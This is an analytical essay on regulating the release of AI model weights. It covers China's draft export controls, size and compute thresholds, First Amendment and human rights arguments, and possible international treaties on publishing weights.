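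Other entries come closer to controlling dangerous abilities directly. The draft prohibits exporting technology for AI-driven generation and mutation of malicious code, and it restricts technology for AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities. It is unclear whether these entries cover general models that are good at such work. In July 2026, the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026) described GLM 5.2, a model by the Chinese company Z.ai, as almost as proficient as Anthropic's Mythos at finding vulnerabilities. The entries more likely cover tools built for the purpose, because if the prohibition covered every model that can write malware, Chinese developers could hardly release a strong coding model, which the ministries clearly don't intend. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) reported that anyone could download the weights of Z.ai's next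 model, GLM-5.3, within a week of the announcement.

AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, have separate entries and criteria. Technology meets one of several alternative criteria if it lets at least 60 agents work together and those agents meet targets for speed and consistency. The prohibited list includes high-performing agents built mainly for defence, core government work or critical infrastructure.

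### Why the size and compute tests disagree

A model can be very large and still take relatively little computing power to train. In a dense model, every weight takes part in processing every token. A mixture-of-experts model divides many of its weights into groups, called experts, and uses only a few groups for each token. The weights it uses for a given token are its active parameters. A common estimate of training compute is:

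compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

The six operations are the same ones that the Bureau of Industry and Security counted for entry 4E091.

Two hypothetical models, neither in the top ten, illustrate how the draft's limits apply. Heron is a mixture-of-experts model with 2.8 trillion weights, 50 billion of them active, trained on 36 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^10) × (3.6 × 10^13), or about 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. That is roughly a ninth of the compute threshold, but the draft restricts Heron because it is well over the size limit. Heron would also reach the compute threshold if its developer trained it on about 333 trillion tokens.

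Granite is a dense model with 500 billion weights, trained on 40 trillion tokens. Its training compute is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13), or 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. Granite has only a quarter of the weights needed to meet the size test, but the draft restricts it because of its compute. Granite has less than a fifth as many weights as Heron but took about 11 times as much compute to train. Entry 4E091, which was based only on compute, would have covered Granite but not Heron.

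The size test matters because Chinese developers build models like Heron. Kimi K3, which the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Science and Technology Daily's *Domestic Open-Source Models Reach New Heights in Parameter Count* (2026). Rong lists two more models above the limit, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, is below the limit.

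Size is a worse guide to capability than compute, though. A developer could stay under the limit with a model of 1.9 trillion weights, and might make it better than a larger model by training it for longer. The ranking test would still cover that model if it performed well enough. Size does affect how much memory a user needs to run a model. At one byte each, Heron's weights would fill 2.8 terabytes, far more than a personal computer's memory. The size test therefore covers the models that individuals would find hardest to run, which is odd if the aim is to keep models from small groups of criminals.

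### What counts as an export

Under the ministry's general principle, a transaction counts as a technology export if it moves restricted technology out of China. *The Commerce Ministry Explains the Revision of the Export Catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026), a Xinhua news agency report, gives the spokesperson's answers on how this principle applies to the ways companies sell or share AI models.

| What the Chinese developer does | Treatment under the draft |
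|---|---|
| Lets foreign users reach a restricted model through an API, an app, a website or online software | Not a model export |
| Puts a lightweight version on users' own devices | Not a model export |
| Publishes the weights of a restricted model | Export, with an automatic licence or similar |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud servers abroad | Export, may qualify for an automatic licence |
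| Installs a restricted model on a foreign customer's servers | Export, normally with an ordinary licence |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |

The draft controls do not cover API access, whereas in June 2026 the American government treated foreigners' use of Anthropic's hosted models as something export law could stop. The Chinese position follows from the ministry's principle as long as the weights stay on servers in China. If a company serves its foreign users from a data centre in Singapore, it has moved the weights there and needs a licence for that transfer.

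The exclusion for users' own devices is harder to derive from the principle, because a model on a phone in Jakarta has left China. The ministry may assume that a version small enough for a phone no longer contains the restricted technology. That would usually be true under the size test but is less certain under the other tests.

Under these rules it is easier to publish weights than to send them to one customer. Suppose an Indonesian bank wants its own copy of ERNIE 5.0, which Baidu has kept closed. Baidu would have to apply for an ordinary licence, and officials could refuse. If Baidu posted the same weights online, it would qualify for an automatic licence and the bank could download them. The American rule of January 2025 had much the same effect. The Chinese ministry, at least, says it prefers publication because it wants to support open-source development.

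### Permission for the first release

The draft would treat the first release of a restricted model differently from later copying, though this is an inference from two statements. The announcement excludes technology that has already entered the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar means. The spokesperson's answers list the act of open-sourcing AI technology among the technology exports that qualify for "automatic licensing and other facilitation measures", under which companies can export almost as soon as they file.

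If open-sourcing were outside the controls from the start, it would not need a licence. The natural reading is that a developer needs permission to publish a restricted model's weights for the first time, and that anyone may then copy them or send them abroad without permission. Rong applies this freedom to copy and export to models that were public before the announcement, and concludes that the draft does not really restrict the open versions of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max despite their size.

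The first half is somewhat less certain because it depends on a spokesperson's explanation of a draft. The words "other facilitation measures" could also allow something lighter than a licence, such as keeping the present registration. In either case, a developer would have to notify the government before publishing, which American developers do not have to do for model weights.

Officials normally grant an automatic licence to everyone who files the right papers, and governments use such licences mainly to monitor trade. For restricted models, the draft would therefore give the Chinese government advance notice of a release but no obvious power to refuse it. The government could later make the licence discretionary for some models, and by then the forms and definitions would be in place and developers would be used to complying. The draft is much stricter on prohibited technology. The lawyer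 Liu Hongmei, who took part in discussions of the draft, told Yuyuan Tantian that companies may not export it at all, so a developer presumably could not publish a model trained on core data even with notice.

The exclusion for public technology covers technology that has entered the public domain and, like the American definition of "published", does not expressly require that the release was lawful. If a developer posted a restricted model without a licence, the authorities could presumably punish the developer, but other people's copies might well be outside the controls. That is probably sensible, since nobody could recall those copies.

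Adapted models are another difficulty. If a company in Hangzhou takes the public weights of Kimi K3, trains them further on its own data and sells the result privately to a customer in Dubai, the new weights are not public. The adapted model still has 2.8 trillion weights, so on a literal reading the company would need an ordinary licence. Entry 4E091 had an allowance for this situation, but none appears in the announcement or the spokesperson's answers.

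The Chinese draft controls the first release of model weights and exempts only later copies. The Dutch government made a similar distinction in 2012, when it required a licence for Ron Fouchier's bird flu manuscripts, although anyone could read the papers once they were in print. One argument for exempting published information is that controlling it is futile once it is public, and the Chinese draft fits that argument better than the Commerce Department's rule does.

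### From closed-door talks to a draft

Chinese officials had been discussing limits on foreign access to the country's best models, open and closed, since June 2026. Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls* describes closed-door talks led by the Commerce Ministry and involving the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (Z.ai). The options ranged from light registration for basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

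Reuters reported on the plans on 7 July. According to RANE's summary of the report, officials were also considering restricting funding for AI start-ups and making it a national security offence to steal or leak Chinese companies' model technology. Two weeks later, Yang (2026) wrote in *China weighs stricter AI and chip export curbs* that the measures might also target foreign purchases of advanced start-ups and could appear in the next revision of the catalogue. The October draft is much closer to the milder of these options, at least for open models.

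The timing doesn't show whether the draft was a response to the United States cutting foreigners off from Anthropic's two best models. The talks began in the same month as the cutoff, but Yuyuan Tantian says only that work on the draft began in the first half of 2026.

Rong points to an earlier cause, the attempted sale of Manus. The company behind Manus, an AI agent developed in China, moved its headquarters and core staff to Singapore in summer 2025. That December, the American company Meta announced it would buy Manus for $2 billion to $2.5 billion. Chinese regulators prohibited the purchase in April 2026, and Manus announced in August that the deal was off. The registration duty fits this explanation well because its main triggers are selling technology, licensing it abroad and letting a foreign owner take over, and a deal like Meta's would probably have involved at least one of these.

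During the same months, China's leaders continued to endorse open models. In his speech opening the 2026 World AI Conference, Xi Jinping called on countries to "encourage open source, openness, collaboration and sharing".

### What Beijing wants

Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) reports that the government describes the revision as routine and aimed at no particular country. The spokesperson also argues on safety grounds that some of these technologies could help someone attack critical infrastructure and would be dangerous in the hands of non-state actors or malicious entities, and that AI must stay under human control. These concerns explain the entries on malicious code quite well, but not why an automatic licence should be enough for publishing a frontier model, since anyone, including a hostile group, could then download the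 weights.

Rong sees the draft as putting "technology sovereignty" first. On this view, the catalogue defines which technologies are national assets before Chinese companies expand abroad, and gives China leverage in international AI negotiations. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) quotes Chinese analysts who similarly argue that China used to depend on importing technology but now exports it too, so it has core technology to protect. This reading explains the draft's treatment of private sales and takeovers. It explains the treatment of open releases less well, because they give the same technology to foreign competitors for free.

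The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, suggests that China is lenient because it cannot buy as many advanced chips as the United States and makes up for this in software, by releasing models that developers around the world can improve. Open models may also help Chinese chipmakers compete with the software built around Nvidia's chips. If this is right, strict limits on open releases would deprive China of one of its main ways of coping with American chip controls.

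Analysts at Trivium China, a consultancy, think Beijing is balancing the competitiveness of its models against security risks and its own ability to control them. They read Xi's speech as a sign that China will stay committed to open source while regulating it more tightly. Their view fits the draft best. The draft would license every open release automatically, which a government concerned only with security would be unlikely to do, but it would also require advance notice, which would be unnecessary if the government wanted only market share.

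Yuyuan Tantian also defends openness on safety grounds. It argues that training a leading model takes tens of thousands of chips but testing one for dangerous abilities takes far fewer, so open weights let many more institutions find and reproduce its flaws. Testing does take far fewer chips, but once the weights are out, testers who find a serious flaw can only warn people about it. This is a good argument for letting some of them test the model before its release.

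Events since October do not suggest that China is ending open releases. In November Moonshot published the full weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which People's Daily's *Domestic Models Lead the Global Open-Source Ecosystem* (2026) calls the largest open model in the world. Kimi K3 had 2.8 trillion parameters, so its successor must be well above the size limit. People's Daily, the Communist Party's official newspaper, did not mention whether Moonshot had registered the release. It praised Chinese open models for passing 10 billion downloads worldwide and for giving developing countries cheap access to advanced AI. Because the government takes credit for those downloads, it will probably be slow to refuse a licence, at least until a Chinese model alarms it as much as Fable did the US government.

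## Whether free-speech law protects the publication of weights

If the United States copied China's proposed licence for first releases, developers would challenge it under the First Amendment. No court appears to have ruled on whether publishing weights is protected speech. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) notes that the Supreme Court has never decided whether software is speech. Anthropic won a free-speech ruling against the Pentagon in August 2026, but Law360's *Anthropic Judge Rejects Trump's Nat'l Security 'Blank Check'* reports that the ruling concerned retaliation for the company's public criticism of the government, not Anthropic's models.

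The closest decision involving an AI model is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), in which a mother sued a chatbot company after her son's suicide. The company sought dismissal on free-speech grounds, but a federal judge in Florida refused because it had not explained why "words strung together by an LLM are speech". The case later settled. It concerned a model's answers, and weights are harder to defend as speech because nobody can read them.

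### Instructions or data

*There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024) replies to digital-rights groups and academics who had warned that export controls on weights might be unconstitutional. Rozenshtein accepts that source code can be speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to one another, but argues that weights mostly function as instructions to a machine. As an illustration, he prints the code of a toy model beside its weights. Anyone who knows a little Python can follow the code, but even a skilled engineer could not say what the weights mean.

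He also borrows another of Orin Kerr's examples, a new kind of padlock. The padlock is not speech just because the best way to explain it may be to hand it over and let someone take it apart, since by that reasoning every object would be speech about itself.

Rozenshtein, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield took the argument further in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They argued that weights fail the Supreme Court's test for expressive conduct because they carry no particular message that an audience would understand. They noted that no person writes a model's weights and that leading researchers needed months to begin unpacking a medium-sized model. Trevino and Nikolich (2026), in *Securing the Weights*, also classify sharing weights as conduct. But the test is less decisive than the Lawfare essay suggests. In *Hurley* (1995), a case about a parade,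 the Court said that the First Amendment protects abstract paintings and nonsense verse, which have no particular message.

Paradis (2024) makes the opposing case in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*. Computer scientists distinguish an algorithm from the data it works on, and Paradis classes weights as data. He would let the government regulate algorithms fairly freely, since they are instructions. But a language model's weights represent an enormous body of human writing, and people decide what goes into it. A model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained only on MSNBC transcripts. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about social media moderation, the Supreme Court described compiling other people's speech as expressive, even when a company does it with algorithms. Paradis concludes that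 laws aimed at the size, development or release of language models should face strict scrutiny. He does not extend this to other kinds of models, such as those for protein folding.

Paradis answers the point that weights are unreadable numbers by comparing them to the etchings on a CD, which nobody can read either. The comparison is limited because a CD player plays the song that the record company chose to sell, whereas a model answers questions its developer never saw. Paradis concedes that models abstract their data much more than a CD does, but he finds nothing in existing law that makes this difference matter.

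The argument from editorial choice is better, but it has little to do with the abilities that worry governments. A developer who picks training texts may well be expressing a view about politics or good writing, but is probably not expressing anything by ending up with a model that can attack a power grid. Much of the later training also rewards the model for succeeding at tasks, such as writing a program that passes its tests, which is hard to describe as compiling speech.

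Even if weights are speech, courts would not automatically apply strict scrutiny to limits on publishing them. In *Turner Broadcasting v. FCC* (1994), the Supreme Court agreed that cable companies exercise editorial judgment when they choose channels. But it applied intermediate scrutiny to a law requiring them to carry local stations, because the law did not depend on what the stations broadcast. Hyperdimensional's *Is AI in Trouble at the Supreme Court?* expresses doubt that *Moody* will do much to block AI regulation, since some of the justices seemed unsure that an AI system's choices express anyone's will.

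### What people do with weights

Both accounts leave out some of the ways people use weights. A graduate student might train a tiny model to do clock arithmetic, work out how it does this, and publish the weights so that readers can check her explanation. Hardly anyone would download the file to do arithmetic. She would be publishing it as evidence, much as a chemist publishes a table of measurements. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), a case about pharmacy records, the Supreme Court said that creating and sharing information is speech, which helps her argue that free-speech law protects the publication.

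Researchers also examine large models for flaws (industry letter posted by Microsoft, 2026). Rozenshtein anticipates the comparison with scientific data and answers that people use weights mainly to run a model, not to describe some underlying reality. That is surely true of a leading model, which most people download to perform tasks, but not of the student's model. A court that looked at each use separately, as the Third Circuit did with gun files, could protect her release but not a frontier developer's. A danger threshold would almost never apply to models like hers.

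Developers usually publish weights together with readable code and a paper. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms, because people write them, discuss them and teach them in graduate courses. They compare a model to a skyscraper, whose plans communicate ideas between architects and engineers but whose lift shafts are purely functional. This distinction strengthens the case of a government that restricts only the weights, since the developer can still explain everything in words and code. The developer can reply that nobody can fully check the paper without the model, although supervised access would partly meet that objection.

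People who want to use a model may have a stronger free-speech claim than the people who publish it. Rozenshtein accepts that the government could not ban the sale of a video game merely because its object code is unprotected, and that limits on weights might similarly violate users' rights. He thinks the users' claim seldom matters because most people use hosted models. It may matter more to someone whose account a company can close. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom* presents open models as a tool for activists against authoritarian governments.

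*AI + 1A* (Barthold 2026), a paper for the think tank TechFreedom, bases its case for protecting AI answers largely on the public's right to receive information. In *Smith v. California* (1959), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made a bookseller liable for any obscene book in his shop, because he would have stocked fewer books and his customers would have lost access to lawful ones. A licence requirement for weights could similarly deprive people of harmless answers along with dangerous ones. Salib accepts that AI outputs get some protection, but only the weaker kind that applies to tools for speaking and listening, such as loudspeakers. If that is right, users could insist on intermediate scrutiny even when the weights themselves are not speech.

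The right to receive information would also limit an American ban on downloading Chinese weights. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from abroad until the addressee asked for it in writing. An American who wants the weights has First Amendment rights in such a case even though the developer in Hangzhou has none.

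### Corley and TikTok

In *Corley*, the 2001 case about a DVD-unlocking program called DeCSS, the Second Circuit gave code less protection than other instructions because a program can produce its result at the click of a mouse, while a recipe or blueprint produces nothing until a person understands it and acts on it. The court therefore treated the ban on DeCSS as content-neutral, and it upheld an order against both posting the program and knowingly linking to copies elsewhere.

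The reasoning applies well to weights, because a model runs whether or not anyone understands it. But DeCSS had essentially one function, which the statute prohibited, while a model has thousands. The statute in *Corley* also banned a kind of tool outright rather than requiring an official to approve each publication, so the decision offers little guidance on licensing.

Later courts have mostly sided with the government on code, according to Mark and Scher. In 2008, for example, an engineer accused of illegally exporting nuclear simulation software argued that code is speech, but a federal court in Arizona refused to dismiss the charges. That case concerned a private export rather than publication.

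The Supreme Court's most relevant recent decision is *TikTok v. Garland* (January 2025). Congress had required the Chinese company ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the app stores and hosting services that kept it running in the United States. The Court upheld the law with no dissents. It assumed, without deciding, that the First Amendment applied, and found the law content-neutral because Congress wanted to stop the Chinese government from collecting data on some 170 million American users. It applied intermediate scrutiny, gave substantial weight to the government's predictions about what China might do, and did not require the least restrictive solution.

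The Nation (2025) called the TikTok decision very good news for the regulation of AI. A court could reason the same way about weights: assume they are speech, accept that the government's concern is what the model can do, and defer to the government's assessment of the danger. But the justices stressed that their decision was narrow and depended on a foreign adversary's control of a huge platform. The law also let TikTok continue under another owner with the same videos, whereas a developer who is refused a licence for weights cannot publish them at all. That developer might also be an American company with no foreign ties.

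### A licence put to the test

Suppose Congress passed a statute on these terms:

- Developers need a licence to publish a model's weights if the model exceeds a danger level in a test that the government has made public.
- In the test, people without training attempt a harmless imitation of a dangerous laboratory task. Some have the new model, with its safeguards stripped out, and others have the best model that anyone can already download.
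- The danger level is 15 percentage points above the result for the downloadable model.
- The agency has 30 days to decide, and a missed deadline counts as approval.
- To refuse, it must go to court within ten days and prove that publication would materially raise the risk of an attack causing mass casualties.
- Papers, source code and hosted access need no licence.

If 20% of the people using the downloadable model finish the task and 55% of those using the new model do, the difference is 35 points and the developer needs a licence.

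If a court considered weights unprotected and saw no serious burden on users, it would require only a rational reason for the statute, which would easily meet that standard. Otherwise the court would have to decide whether the law is content-based. The government would argue that the law regulates an ability. The developer would answer that the examiner tests the model by reading what it writes about biology, so the law depends on the subject of the text. Mark and Scher, who support licensing, admit there is a legitimate chance that a court would agree with the developer. A test of whether a model can break into a simulated computer network would be easier to defend, because the examiner could check whether the model broke in and ignore what it wrote.

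Under intermediate scrutiny, preventing mass casualties is plainly an important government interest. The government would still have to show that the danger is real, and an imitation task is imperfect evidence because real attackers also need equipment, materials and time. The comparison with downloadable models strengthens the case for the statute. Without it, the statute might block a model that adds nothing to what people already have, and a court could reasonably question what the restriction achieves. The exemption for papers, code and hosted access keeps the burden on expression fairly small. If the government had decent evidence of the danger, a court would probably uphold the statute.

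The Lawfare essay reaches a similar conclusion about California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed, so no court considered it. The bill would have required developers of the largest models either to rule out certain catastrophic abilities or to take precautions that were probably impossible with an open release. The essay compares such a rule to a ban on open fires in a dry year, which is lawful even though it temporarily prevents protesters from burning effigies. The conclusion would be different if officials rejected every safety certificate unread or deliberately set a standard that no developer could meet.

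Strict scrutiny would be much harder to satisfy. The government's interest is compelling, but the developer would argue that the law suppresses a great deal of harmless use to prevent a small amount of dangerous use, and that other measures would restrict less speech. For instance, the government could require laboratories that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders, or require developers to remove dangerous biological knowledge from models before release. The government would have to prove that these measures would be inadequate. It could fairly reply that users can sometimes train the knowledge back in, and that nobody can recall the weights if the screening fails. The result would depend almost entirely on the evidence about how well these measures work.

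Mark and Scher cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) as support. In that case, the Supreme Court let the government prohibit training designated terrorist groups in law and peaceful dispute resolution, without proof that an attack was imminent. They argue that an open release could similarly save dangerous groups time and resources. *Holder* shows that the Court will accept a prediction about future violence even when it examines a law closely. But the statute covered only help given to a terrorist group or in coordination with one, and a developer who posts weights for everyone is not coordinating with any group. The Court also emphasised that people remained free to speak independently.

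The licence might also be an unlawful prior restraint. Mark and Scher conclude that weights are probably unprotected, but they analyse limits on open release as an "administrative prior restraint" because they want legislators to assume strong protection and avoid losing in court. The hypothetical statute has all three *Freedman* safeguards, though it might not need them all. In *Thomas v. Chicago Park District* (2002), the Court upheld a content-neutral permit system for large events in parks without requiring the city to start the court case itself.

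Some refusals would violate the First Amendment even if the procedure were good. The censors in *Freedman* had to prove that a film was obscene, and the First Amendment does not protect obscenity. Courts have not recognised a similar category for dangerous models. The Lawfare essay suggests that hazardous outputs could count as speech integral to crime or as help for terrorists, but a developer who publishes a general model normally has no criminal purpose. If a court thought that weights were fully protected, it might require proof of direct and immediate harm, as Justice Stewart did in the Pentagon Papers case. A release that helps an unknown person do something terrible two years later would be unlikely to meet that standard.

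This uncertainty is a good reason to follow Vagle's advice and build speech protections into any licensing scheme. Deadlines and judicial review would burden the government little, and leaving them out could lead a court to strike down the whole statute. The main drawback is that the agency would have to present evidence about dangerous abilities to a judge, sometimes in secret. In the hydrogen bomb case, the government's own court filings helped confirm what it was trying to hide.

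*The Supreme Court's Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* (Thorlin, 2026) describes a narrow path left by the Court's rulings for federal regulation of open-weight models. Limits on agency authority are an obstacle alongside free-speech law. The Commerce Department can amend its own export exemption, but Mark and Scher expect that a general licence for releasing models would need a new statute, because the Court wants clear authority from Congress before an agency decides questions of great economic or political importance.

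### Human rights law outside the United States

In most other countries, courts applying the main human rights treaties interpret expression broadly and focus mainly on whether the restriction is justified, rather than first deciding whether something is speech and then choosing a level of scrutiny.

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds, through any medium and "regardless of frontiers." That last phrase matters for export controls, which single out readers abroad. A state may restrict expression only by law, and only when necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. In a 2011 general comment, the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the treaty, said that such a law must be precise enough for people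 to follow and must not give officials unfettered discretion. The Committee also said that the state must identify the specific threat and show a direct and immediate connection between it and the expression.

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which binds the 46 members of the Council of Europe, has a similar structure. The European Court of Human Rights asks four questions about a restriction, and the hypothetical statute would do reasonably well on all of them.

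| Requirement | How the licence would fare |
|---|---|
| Legality | Good, because developers can see the test and run it themselves before they apply |
| Legitimate aim | Good, since the article lists national security, public safety and health |
| Necessity | Depends on evidence that the model adds a serious danger and that milder measures would fail |
| Proportionality | Fairly good, because papers, code and hosted access stay free and a judge reviews each refusal quickly |

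Weights probably fall within Article 10 even though people cannot read them. In *Autronic v. Switzerland* (1990), a company wanted to receive Soviet television with a satellite dish. The European Court held that the article covers the means of receiving information as well as its content, and that companies can rely on it.

The Court does not forbid prior restraints, but it examines them with particular care. *Observer and Guardian v. United Kingdom* (1991) concerned *Spycatcher*, the memoirs of a former British intelligence officer. English courts had stopped two newspapers from reporting his allegations. The European Court accepted this for the first year, while the material was still largely confidential, but held that the order violated Article 10 once the book was on sale in the United States and people were bringing copies into Britain. A European government could therefore defend a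 licence requirement for the first release of weights much more easily than a ban on copies that are already widely available. The Chinese draft makes the same distinction.

Some existing rules would do worse than the hypothetical statute. The ITAR's "otherwise advisable" standard would probably fail the legality requirement, and the top-ten test in the Chinese draft might also fail if nobody specifies the ranking.

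These treaties have limited force in the two countries that matter most. The United States ratified the Covenant in 1992 but declared that its main articles do not take effect in American courts without further legislation. China signed it in 1998 but has never ratified it. European developers have stronger protection because national courts apply the Convention. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights also says that scientific research "shall be free of constraint", though it allows proportionate limits. No international human rights court or committee appears to have considered model weights.

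Human rights law also includes a right to share in scientific progress. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 recognizes it, and Article 15 of the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights makes it a treaty obligation and requires states to respect the freedom that research needs. China has ratified the covenant and the United States has not. A laboratory in Nairobi that cannot afford a hosted model could use this right to make a serious argument for open weights. But the right does not require every model to be downloadable, because the covenant allows limits that promote the general welfare, and a government could meet part of its duty by arranging free or supervised access.

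## What an international agreement on publishing weights could require

Human rights law lets a government restrict the publication of a dangerous model if it can show that the restriction is necessary. Governments can also commit to such restrictions by treaty, since international law lets them agree to almost anything short of grave wrongs such as slavery or genocide. Their human rights duties would still apply, so any law implementing the treaty would have to be clear and proportionate. No treaty in force appears to require states to stop private developers from publishing weights, but several contain duties that drafters could adapt.

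### Treaties that reach private conduct

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, mainly governs what states do and sets no rules on what their citizens may publish. The five recognised nuclear powers promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone. The other members promise not to acquire them and accept inspections, and in return the treaty recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology.

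Article IV of the Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, requires each member to prohibit and prevent the development and production of biological weapons anywhere on its territory, including by private parties. This duty covers germs, toxins and the means of delivering them, but the article does not mention information. Article X encourages the fullest possible exchange of scientific knowledge for peaceful purposes. A government that let a developer publish a model with dangerous biological knowledge would therefore not obviously breach the Convention.

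UN Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted in 2004, requires every UN member, including states that never joined the weapons treaties, to outlaw attempts by non-state actors to acquire nuclear, chemical or biological weapons and to control exports of related technology. A state that put weights on its control list because of a biological danger could cite the resolution, as the Haarlem court did in Ron Fouchier's bird flu case, but the resolution does not require any state to list weights. The Council could impose that requirement on all members at once with a new resolution, though any of its five permanent members could veto it. If the resolution passed, the European Court of Human Rights would still presume, under its ruling in *Al-Jedda v. United Kingdom* (2011), that the Council did not mean states to violate human rights unless it clearly said so.

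The closest precedent for software is the 2001 Budapest Convention on Cybercrime. Members must make it a crime to distribute a program "designed or adapted primarily" for offences such as breaking into computers, if the distributor intends that use. The Convention protects tools for authorised security testing and lets members opt out of much of the duty, as the United States did in part. It would not cover most open models, because their developers design them for general use. A clause on weights would have to depend on what a model can do, just as New Jersey's law on gun files depends on what the files can be used to make.

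Members could breach trade law if they blocked downloads from countries outside the agreement. World Trade Organization (WTO) rules cover goods and services, and it is unclear how a free file would be classified. If the rules apply, members could invoke the security exceptions, which let a state take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security in certain situations, such as arms trafficking or an emergency in international relations. In 2019 a WTO panel, hearing a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, held that it could judge for itself whether such an emergency existed. A general worry about future models might not qualify. A separate exception covers action under a Security Council decision and would be safer to rely on. Members could also seek a waiver, as governments did in 2003 for a scheme that restricts trade in rough diamonds with countries outside it.

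### What a treaty could change in American law

A treaty could not override the First Amendment. In *Reid v. Covert* (1957), the Supreme Court overturned the court-martial of a civilian who had killed her husband, an American sergeant, at an air base in England, even though an agreement with Britain allowed the military trial. Justice Hugo Black, writing for four justices, wrote that "no agreement with a foreign nation" can free Congress from the limits in the Constitution.

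The Court applied the same principle to speech in *Boos v. Barry* (1988). The District of Columbia had banned signs criticising a foreign government within 500 feet of its embassy, and defended the ban partly by citing the United States' duty under international law to protect the dignity of embassies. The Court struck down the ban and held that an international duty does not automatically make the government's interest compelling.

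A treaty could still help the government in court. Under the test in Peter Junger's case, the government must show that its rule actually reduces the harm. That would be much easier to show if China had accepted the same limit.

*Missouri v. Holland* (1920), sometimes cited for a broader treaty power, concerns the division of power between the federal government and the states. Lower courts had ruled that Congress could not protect migratory birds by an ordinary statute. After the United States made a treaty with Britain, acting for Canada, the Supreme Court upheld a new statute carrying out the treaty. Congress has little need of a treaty to regulate weights, because it can already regulate interstate and foreign commerce.

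In *Bond v. United States* (2014), prosecutors used the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention to charge Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on the car, door and letterbox of her husband's lover, causing a minor burn on the woman's thumb. The Supreme Court refused to read that law as covering an ordinary local assault without a clear sign that Congress wanted it to. A statute on weights should therefore define precisely what counts as publication and which models are dangerous, rather than copy broad treaty language and leave prosecutors to interpret it.

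Congress would have to pass a statute to implement a treaty on publishing weights. Many treaties have no direct effect in American courts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), and a treaty alone cannot create a federal crime. Two-thirds of the Senate must also consent before the president can ratify a treaty. The Commerce Department could carry out part of a less formal agreement without Congress by amending its export rules, but it would probably need a statute to impose duties on hosting sites.

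Congress has previously restricted the publication of software to implement a treaty. The 1998 statute at issue in *Corley*, the DVD-unlocking case, implemented two copyright treaties that required members to protect digital locks, but it still had to pass an ordinary First Amendment test. When the United States ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, it refused any duty to restrict speech that its Constitution protects. The Senate might attach the same reservation to an agreement on weights. Other governments would then be agreeing to a restriction that a court could strike down in the United States.

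### What existing drafts regulate

The most detailed public draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants governments to stop anyone from creating superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would ban training above 10^24 FLOP. Training between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility.

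Articles I to IX of the draft, which cover training, chips and research, do not forbid anyone to publish weights. The nearest provision is in Article VIII, which bars members from sharing prohibited research, including by publishing or hosting it. Prohibited research means research into making general AI more capable or cheaper to train, so it does not include finished models. The same paragraph bars "providing controlled tools", which might be stretched to cover a model that is good at AI research. On a plain reading, though, the draft would let a company publish the weights of a very powerful closed model that it had trained before the agreement.

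Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained above their draft agreement's limit by mid-2025, many of them with public weights, and concede that preventing people from using them is not feasible. The draft would instead ban further training of older models with more than 10^23 FLOP. By their figures, 16 H100s could do that much training in about ten weeks, so even an unmonitored owner could get close to the limit. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less compute, since fine-tuning a model with 50 billion active weights on ten million tokens takes about 3 × 10^18 FLOP.

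The limit on chips would restrict open models more. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which takes up about 800 gigabytes when compressed to half a byte per weight. Kimi K3 would take up about 1,400 gigabytes, so most people could run it only in a monitored facility, or very slowly.

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) likewise starts with large training runs. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), an earlier draft that borrows from the NPT and the Chemical Weapons Convention, would also impose a moratorium on dangerous development. If such a treaty worked, dangerous new weights would not exist, and a rule about publishing them would matter less. But a government that thinks it is winning the race would have to give up a great deal. An agreement limited to publication would be easier to accept because every member could go on training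 models, selling access to them and using them in secret, but it would do nothing about the dangers of closed models.

The EU's AI Act is the closest existing law to a multinational rule on open models. It exempts developers of open models from some duties, such as preparing technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training uses more than 10^25 FLOP, though a developer can try to rebut the presumption. Developers of models with systemic risk must test them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models against theft, whether or not the weights are open.

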